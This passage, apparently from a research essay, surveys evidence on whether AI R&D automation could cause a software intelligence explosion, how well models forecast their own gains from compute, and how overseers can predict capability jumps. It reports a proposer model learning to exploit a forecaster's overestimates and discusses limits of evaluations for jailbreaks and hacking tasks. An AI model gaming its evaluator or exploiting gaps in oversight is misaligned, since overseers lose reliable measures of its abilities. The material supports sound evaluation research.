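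Economists have a model for what Yudkowsky wanted to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it as

growth rate of A = θ E^λ / A^β.

A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the return to research effort. Each doubling of the total research to date doubles efficiency roughly r times.

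Suppose AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling their efficiency would let twice as many run, so E would rise in proportion to A, and the growth rate would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and just over one month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

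Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish. Its developers estimate the Elo gain from each update, and Epoch AI converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have raised Elo by the same amount. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is also consistent with the data.

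Converting Elo into computing time avoids the choice between rating and strength, but it makes the result depend on the gain per doubling. If a doubling of computing time were worth 17 per cent fewer points than Epoch AI assumed, each update would count as more doublings, and r would rise to 1. In the Stockfish developers' 10-second matches, switching from unbalanced to balanced openings reduced the gain per doubling by a third. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether r for chess research is above or below the threshold of 1.

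An r below 1 would still allow rapid progress for a while. With r = 0.83, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency would double seven times in just over 11 months, a 128-fold gain.

Central estimates for other software fields were above 1, though they came from much weaker data. Forethought reports 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It initially estimated r for AI software at about 1 to 4, after adding improvements not included in the efficiency figures.

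### Experiments need compute

These estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from hardware. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and they had more computing power every year in the periods studied. If the stock of chips were fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Forethought lowers its range for r to about 0.5 to 2 in response to this objection. It also gives reasons the bottleneck might be less severe. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

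Ho and Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the correction could be much larger. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the input to research at OpenAI. If compute stays fixed and the number of researchers doubles, total input rises by only 26 per cent (the cube root of two is about 1.26). This cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, and all their central estimates fall below 1. If research can't progress at all without more compute, even a high r wouldn't produce an explosion.

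How far researchers can replace compute is hard to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines spending at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Researchers and compute appear to be good substitutes when the paper measures compute in raw operations, but they hardly substitute at all when it measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The choice of measure therefore matters for the inputs to research as well as the results.

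*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how much a point of capability is worth to research, using an index that combines scores from many AI benchmarks. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point added more than about 15 per cent to research effort. A rough calculation from the previous two years puts the actual figure below that. Time saved on individual tasks can overstate the benefit, because human labour is only one input to research.

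Better measurements would still cover only a limited range, and Forethought's 2026 paper shows that returns over such a range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they may change later. The time each redesign takes also matters. If every new version takes at least a month to build and test, there can be at most twelve a year, however large each improvement is. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, adds that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily make the next arrive sooner, and that rising testing costs may slow growth.

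### Compute for the same design and for a new one

According to *The Curve of Capability*, some of the strongest Go programs of the late 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge and gained nothing from faster processors. Suppose such a program could forecast its own gains. It could correctly forecast no benefit from running its existing design on a faster computer, but it could not tell from that flat curve that a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, would soon let Go programs benefit from each doubling of compute.

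Chess programs have also improved in ways that their compute curves couldn't show. By Yudkowsky's figures, the 2000s program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth as many arithmetic operations per second.

The opposite error is also possible. A program that gains 100 rating points each time its search doubles may already be close to the best design its developers can find, so thousands of hours spent testing changes might add almost nothing.

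An agent would need a record of earlier redesigns, including failed ones, to forecast what it would gain by using compute to redesign itself. The record would have to show how much compute each attempt used and how much it helped. Stockfish's developers have much of this information because they test every proposed change. But people proposed those changes, so an agent using the record would still have to estimate how much better or worse its own ideas would be.

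## How well do current AI systems predict their own gains?

Researchers can ask a language model how much it would gain from more computation, then check its answer against the actual gain. Chess engines can't report such a forecast, so their developers have to measure how much a faster machine helps.

To forecast its gain from more compute, a model has to estimate how likely it is to succeed with its present budget, how much compute the task will take, and how far a larger budget would raise its chances. It may be able to estimate one of these but not the others. For example, a model might accurately estimate that it solves 40 per cent of some type of problem within 100,000 tokens, but be unable to predict whether another 100,000 would raise that to 42 per cent or to 70. Researchers have tested predictions of success many times, and several studies in 2026 tested predictions of compute use.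 The evidence on predicting the gain itself consists of one method for small mathematical models and some experiments on related skills.

### Predicting success

Researchers judge predictions of success by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the actual success rate. A simple measure of it is overconfidence, the average estimate minus the actual rate. Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks the model can do from tasks it can't. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solves got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A model that solves 30 per cent of its tasks and estimates 30 per cent for each has no overconfidence, but its AUROC is 0.5.

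In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempted the tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

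Another experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time. It gained a dollar if it succeeded at a contract it had accepted and lost a dollar if it failed. The model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) was accepting only about half the time, and its profit grew, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from estimates that were too high. An agent deciding whether to acquire compute could make the same mistake, even if it reasoned well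 from its forecast.

Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool call (a single action such as opening a file or running a test). All the Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on the others, so their discrimination between the two improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o (May 2024), the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting, including GPT-5.1 (November 2025), did no better than the rest.

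*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from November and December 2025 on 100 harder repairs. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. In another version, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
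|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve discrimination, and may have reduced it. With only 100 tasks, each AUROC has a margin of error of at least 0.12, so the differences between columns could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the model more confident and leads it to give less weight to how hard the task is.

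Gemini 3 Pro's estimate of 77 per cent came from judging finished repairs. Before it started work, its estimates averaged 99 per cent. A model that puts its chance of success at 99 per cent can forecast a gain of at most one percentage point from any amount of extra compute. Gemini 3 Pro failed 78 per cent of the tasks, so it had much more room to improve than that. An agent that acted on such an estimate would turn down compute that might have helped.

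Claude Opus 4.5 shows that falling confidence can be uninformative too. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through the work to 17 per cent at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 on those it failed, so stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts at least as often as failed ones.

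People with a record of past results can correct overconfidence without the model's help. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit known outcomes, a standard statistical method, reduced the average gap between its stated and actual success rates to about one percentage point, compared with 30 points when the model was told to look for bugs. But rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so it can't help separate the tasks the model solves from those it fails. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would be close to 35 per cent for nearly every task.

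Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work started on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

### Predicting cost

An agent's token use is hard to predict because the agent rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history. Over ten steps, the agent reads 5,000 + 10,000 + … + 50,000 = 275,000 tokens. Over twenty steps, it reads 1,050,000, nearly four times as many. An error in the predicted number of steps therefore causes a proportionally larger error in the predicted token use.

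In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models released in 2025 predicted their token use on SWE-bench Verified after inspecting the code, and all of them underestimated it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Some of this error is unavoidable, because token use typically differed by a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of up to 30, between runs by the same model on the same task. Human experts' ratings of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly.

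Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every task and found that runs that used more compute didn't reliably succeed more often. Success rose slightly from the run that used the least compute to the next, then levelled off. In the runs that used a lot of compute, models often reopened and re-edited the same files. An agent that used these records to predict its gains from more compute could wrongly conclude that a bigger budget wouldn't help, since the runs that used more compute had no bigger budget than the others, and many were probably long because something had gone wrong.

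*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of an outside program that learned from completed runs. Its dataset contains 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks. The program divides a run into segments and estimates how many calls each will make, how much it will add to the history and what else it will consume. It then adds the tokens that later segments will use to reread what earlier ones added. In the twenty-step example, the first ten steps leave 50,000 tokens of history, and each of the last ten steps rereads them, which adds 500,000 tokens in total.

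For GPT-5.4 (March 2026) on software repairs, the program's average error before the start was 144,000 tokens, against 152,000 for the agent's own forecast. Once the run was under way, the errors in predicting the remaining token use were 80,000 for the program and 126,000 for the agent. The program's advantage therefore came mostly from making better use of what had already happened in the run. Its ranges were also more reliable. On tasks that GPT-5.4 repeated many times, the program's 90 per cent ranges contained the actual token use 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the agent's.

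A buyer of hardware also needs to know how long jobs will take on it. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models predict the running times of two small language models under 16 combinations of settings, such as the number and length of the inputs. Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B (2026) and GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025), underestimated the times by 99 and 90 per cent respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) was off by 19 per cent on average, and by 8 per cent after seeing five measured examples. A simple statistical model fitted to 32 measurements was off by 5 per cent.

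Claude's accuracy varied with the type of job. For one group of training jobs, its error without examples was 27 per cent, the lowest of any method, but the error rose to 39 per cent when Claude was given five examples. All these jobs involved other models and familiar hardware, so the test doesn't show how well Claude would predict its own speed on a new machine.

### Deciding whether to try again

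A language model can use extra run-time compute by attempting a problem several times and choosing the best answer. Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to improve on the earlier ones. This is the value of computation, applied to language models.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds half the time, that attempts are independent, and that the model can recognise a correct answer. The success rate is 50 per cent after one attempt, 75 after two, 87.5 after three and 93.75 after four. If an extra attempt is worthwhile only when it adds more than 10 percentage points, the model should stop after three. A second attempt adds only 4.75 points on a problem where each attempt succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the same on one where each succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Extra attempts therefore help most on problems of middling difficulty, and a model has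 to be able to identify those problems.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, trained models to make this judgement while writing:

1. The researchers collected about 100,000 attempts at maths problems and recorded which were correct. At every point in an attempt, they could then look up how it ended and how many tokens were still to come.
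2. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and some vocabulary entries are never used. The researchers turned these spare scores into a grid. Each cell stands for a combination of final quality and remaining length, and its score gives the probability of that combination.
3. They trained the model to make the grid match the recorded outcomes, with a penalty for changing how it writes. The forecast then comes out of the same calculation as the next token and needs no extra run of the model.
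4. At regular intervals, a small program uses the grids to compare its options, which include continuing an attempt, dropping it or starting new ones. It picks the set of attempts with the highest value, defined as

E[best final quality] − β × (α × E[total tokens left] + (1 − α) × E[tokens left in the longest attempt]).

Here E is the expected value, and β sets how much token use counts against correct answers. A higher α gives more weight to total computation and less to waiting time, which depends on the longest attempt when several run at once. The program can also set a length limit in advance and cut off any attempt that exceeds it.

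The baseline is a majority vote among three attempts, which uses a similar amount of computation or more. AIME 2024 is a hard school mathematics competition, and the combined test adds three easier sets of problems.

| Model (all from 2025) | AIME 2024, majority vote | AIME 2024, new method | Combined test, majority vote | Combined test, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.1% | 65.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
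| LFM2-1.2B | 49.6% | 60.9% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| LFM2-350M | 26.9% | 38.8% | 68.8% | 74.1% |

The gains were large on hard problems and small on the combined test, where the models already solved most problems on the first attempt. The comparison gave waiting time a weight of 90 per cent and total computation 10 per cent, so the method may have used more computation than voting. But it also outperformed voting when the researchers counted only total computation.

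The forecasts were rough. Manvi and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B attempt each problem in a set 256 times and compared the results with the grid of probabilities it had predicted beforehand. On average, 46 per cent of the predicted probability was in the wrong cells. By the end of an attempt, the model could tell whether its answer was correct 88 per cent of the time. In a version that needed less computation, the researchers trained only the model's last layer. Its forecasts were worse and exaggerated how much the attempts would vary in quality, so it started too many attempts when only total computation was penalised.

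The method never used more than eight attempts per problem, and its gains stopped at what eight attempts could achieve, so these results can't show whether a model could predict the value of a hundred attempts. Beyond some number, new attempts mostly repeat old mistakes, so a forecast that treats them as independent would be too high. Researchers could test longer forecasts by asking a model to predict its score with ten times its usual tokens and then giving it the tokens.

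### Predicting gains from changes to training

Forecasts of gains from more training compute are harder to test, because each check takes a training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where checking 25,600 proposed changes to a training method would cost over 16 million dollars. The researchers instead used GPT-6 Sol (2026) to forecast the results. It received records of 100 real experiments and estimated how much each proposed change would improve a small language model. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026), then learned to write proposals that would get high forecasts.

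Early in this process, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 37 per cent as Qwen learned what GPT-6 Sol favoured. In one case, GPT-6 Sol predicted a clear gain from a change that did harm. Such changes grew from 30 to 79 per cent of the proposals for one family of models.

An agent that compares many ways to use compute and chooses the one with the highest forecast gain will tend to choose one whose gain it has overestimated, even if its forecasts are right on average. A similar error occurs in minimax search when it picks the move that its evaluation function overrates most.

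Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by periodically running the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the real results to GPT-6 Sol's records. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy then stayed between 61 and 69 per cent. Checking the same number of randomly chosen proposals worked less well because it missed many of the overestimates Qwen would exploit. With 200 real experiments in all, Qwen learned to propose changes that, on average, improved results more than twice as much as GPT-6 Sol's own.

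These forecasts were about gains from better methods at a fixed budget, in models much smaller than the forecaster. They provide little evidence about whether GPT-6 Sol could predict its own gains from ten times the training compute.

Models also seem to struggle to judge research proposals without experimental results. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the researchers may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

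### Knowing what would change the forecast

A calculation has value only if it could change a decision, so an agent should know which questions its decision depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify such questions for their own forecasts. A crux here is a question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

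In the cleaner of two tests, small models such as GPT-5.4 nano (2026) forecast 59 basketball games nine times each. All the forecasts used the same scouting reports, which the models also had when they tried to predict the cruxes, the points on which the forecasts would disagree. For one game, a predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually disagreed about how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game.

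The researchers grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. The overlap was smaller than when they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random, so the models systematically predicted the wrong kind of question. Reading one finished forecast helped but still left many cruxes unidentified. Five forecasts revealed 61 per cent of the cruxes found across all nine, and the ninth still added new ones.

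An agent deciding whether to buy compute could therefore learn more by comparing several separate forecasts than by asking itself what matters. Making these forecasts takes extra compute, but little compared with the amount in a large purchase.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models questions about their own behaviour, such as how likely they were to answer a problem correctly or whether a change to the prompt would alter their answer. They then ran each model repeatedly to see what it did.

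Each model was scored against a dummy predictor that used only how often each outcome occurred. If a model's answer changes in 5 per cent of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95 per cent of the time but shows no self-knowledge. The models did somewhat better than the dummy predictor, but with striking lapses. On one simple arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both 2026) predicted that a misleading sentence wouldn't change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

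Zeng and colleagues also trained small open models to predict how often such changes would alter a model's answers. A version of Qwen3-8B (April 2025) predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) better than Llama could. In another pairing, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) had an advantage in predicting themselves. The predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

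This evidence comes from small models and short tasks, and larger models may have more information about themselves. For now, there is little reason to expect a system to forecast its gains better than an outsider with the same records and similar ability. But an outsider may not have the same records, because the grids that Manvi and colleagues used come from inside the model, where its developers can read them but a regulator usually can't.

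## How well can overseers predict a jump?

Once a model is released, users may let it work longer than its testers did or have it try the same task thousands of times, and the developer will probably train its successor with more compute. Overseers worry about jumps, where an ability that hardly shows in a test appears with more computation.

### Longer runs

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measured how much scores depend on the token budget. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and added the institute's earlier results on two sets of hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models. Each model had at least five runs at every task and could keep submitting new answers within a run. In half of the runs on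 the five main benchmarks, the model learned whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one or two of six |
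| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step simulated attack) | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached the limit. This is a low threshold, since a model meets it by gaining only 0.3 of a point over the last doubling of tokens. Gains also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show.

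On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently couldn't get any further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. An overseer who sees a flat curve therefore also has to check how many steps the model completed.

Tests with small token budgets understate newer models more than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off first, while later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models progressed mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them in more of their runs, and less consistently by using fewer tokens per solved task. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old model and a new one both solve 30 per cent of tasks within 100,000 tokens, but that 10 million tokens raise the old one to 35 per cent and the new one to 60. A tester who always stops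 at 100,000 tokens would see no progress between them, so the new model's gain would look like a sudden jump when someone first ran it with a large budget.

These curves can't fall, because each run is scored by its best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best answer makes sense if the overseer is worried about attackers who can check each attempt, but it overstates what an agent would gain if it had to pick the right answer itself.

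Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, counted only the final answer. They also charged every call to the model against one budget, including the calls it used to choose between its own answers. Five cheap models worked on 350 tasks with up to two or four times the tokens allowed for a single attempt:

- In programming, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public example tests raised accuracy by 6.2 points. Writing three and asking the same model to choose lowered it by 8.6.
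- In mathematics, choosing among three answers in this way raised accuracy by 4.0 points.
- In tasks that involved operating apps, every use of the extra tokens lowered average accuracy, by between 4 and 7 points. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its work every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 tasks instead of 78.

Much of the loss in programming occurred because the models often failed to name a valid choice, and the software then submitted nothing. When Yang and colleagues kept the first program in those cases, the loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6 without extra computation. An overseer who had measured only the original set-up could have concluded that more compute made these models worse at programming, when a user could have turned the loss into a gain with a few lines of code.

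Longer reasoning can fail to help even without such faults. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of agents in which a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

### A thousand attempts

Users can also spend run-time compute by trying again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

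chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds at a task 0.1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who runs it only 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The ability would then seem to appear suddenly after release, although the model hadn't changed.

A record of 100 failures doesn't even rule out a much higher success rate. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent would still fail all 100 attempts about one time in twenty, so 3 per cent is the usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a user who made 1,000 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Overseers therefore can't tell from 100 failures alone whether a model can never do the task or would do it for a user who tried enough times.

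Longer records of failure can rule out lower success rates, but they quickly become expensive. Ruling out success rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Showing that 1,000 attempts have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing even one success takes about 300,000. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single run of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dollars for a leading model, so 3,000 runs would cost roughly 9 to 15 million dollars.

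A model's average success rate across many different tasks isn't enough for a forecast. Suppose a model averages 1 per cent over 100 tasks. If it has a 1 per cent chance on each task, 100 attempts per task will solve about 63 of them. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, 100 attempts per task will still solve only one. The forecast depends on how many tasks have a small chance of success and how many have none, and this split is the hardest thing to measure with a few runs.

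### Forecasting from rare successes

A common shortcut is to measure the success rate for small numbers of attempts, plot it on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that this can predict success rates above 100 per cent. The points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and the curve may not be straight until the number of attempts is large.

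Their alternative estimates how the chance of success varies between tasks. It allocates most of the test runs to the tasks with the fewest successes, then fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The forecast is the average over that distribution of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt succeeds with probability p. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99 has a mean of 1 per cent and gives a forecast of k / (99 + k), so the model should solve 50 per cent of tasks within 100 attempts and 91 per cent within 1,000. If every task had exactly a 1 per cent chance, those figures would be 63 and nearly 100 per cent.

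Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). Its forecasts were the closest to the true rates across the models and datasets they tried. But they couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and developers with hundreds of millions of users need forecasts for far more attempts than that. The method also doesn't cover agents that learn from their failures and so become more likely to succeed on later attempts.

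Another approach looks for the prompts most likely to produce a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a given harmful output, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. (This is Erik Jones, not the author of the Hex study.) Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew in a regular way as the number of prompts increased.

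Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the harmful output with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it will keep halving with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 a probability of one in ten. A tester who read only one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

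Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful instructions, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case, and 86 per cent were when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts depend on users writing the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but a determined attacker will look for different ones.

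Agents almost never complete long tasks from start to finish, so testers often start them at several prepared points along the way. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what testers can prove when every run from every point fails. They took a task with four stages and ten failed runs at each, and asked how many attempts (single tries at one stage) an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent.

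The test results cover 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The chance of completing the task is roughly Bp⁴ in the first case and (Bp)⁴/24 in the second, where p is the chance of passing each stage, B is the number of attempts, and both results are small. Doubling the attempts doubles the risk if failures erase progress, but multiplies it by 16 if they don't. An overseer who had the test results but didn't know whether failures erase progress could be wrong by a large factor about how many attempts the results cover.

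Even these limits hold only if the agent's chances at each stage are never better in real use than in the test. An agent that learns between attempts, or finds a route that skips a stage, breaks this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier finding that estimates from separate stages can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

### Sudden abilities

The best-known dispute about jumps concerns training compute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. If an answer has ten parts and counts only when all ten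 are right, a steady rise in accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent per part lifts the score from 3 to 35 per cent.

Scoring only success on the whole task can make smooth progress on its parts look sudden, as can other choices of metric. To predict the whole-task score, an overseer would still need to know how many parts the task has, how accuracy on each part will improve and whether the errors are independent. If the task is breaking into a network, the overseer's concern is success on the whole task.

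Researchers often replace pass-or-fail scores with a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but this measure can be a poor guide for very weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7 and 3.0 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and ranked them by the probability they gave to worked solutions. This ranking had no useful relation to the models' true ranking. The same measure did somewhat better on a mathematics competition.

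### Predicting benchmark scores

Later studies disagree about how well small models predict the benchmark scores of large ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a predictable curve in training compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) usually finds no such curve; scores often fall, fluctuate or suddenly rise as models grow. Both can be right, because the second study shows that a curve found with one set of training data or test questions may not hold for another. A developer that keeps its methods fixed is therefore better placed to predict scores than an outsider comparing models from several companies.

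Forecasts also improve when they don't assume a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that was trained on the histories of many models and then used to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. The error on a task whose accuracy jumps could still be much larger, because 2.0 is an average over all 66 tasks.

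The hardest case is a benchmark on which every small model scores close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. Van Adrichem and colleagues get around this by giving the models help. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a second model that has the solution influence each word, and measure how accuracy rises with the amount of help. They then fit one formula to all the results. Apart from a lower and an upper limit, it is

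accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c)),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In the formula, showing a model part of the solution substitutes for training compute. Suppose that showing another tenth of the solution helps as much as doubling the compute, and that a small model solves 25 per cent of the problems when shown half the solution. That half helps as much as five doublings, so a model with 32 times the compute should solve 25 per cent with no help. Jones used a similar idea in Hex, with small boards as the easier version of the task.

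The main test used Delphi, a series of language models trained in the same way with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved at most 2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the largest solved 25.9 per cent. The new method predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

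Help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across all the model families and benchmarks tested. The ordinary curve sometimes failed badly. From the two smallest models in one family, it predicted a score of nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

These results are impressive, but the researchers already had the large models when they made the forecasts. The Delphi forecasts also depended on training several copies of each small model with different random seeds, and with one copy each, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. An overseer who wanted to forecast a dangerous ability this way would need worked solutions to the dangerous tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the agent finish it, but they haven't tested that.

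### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

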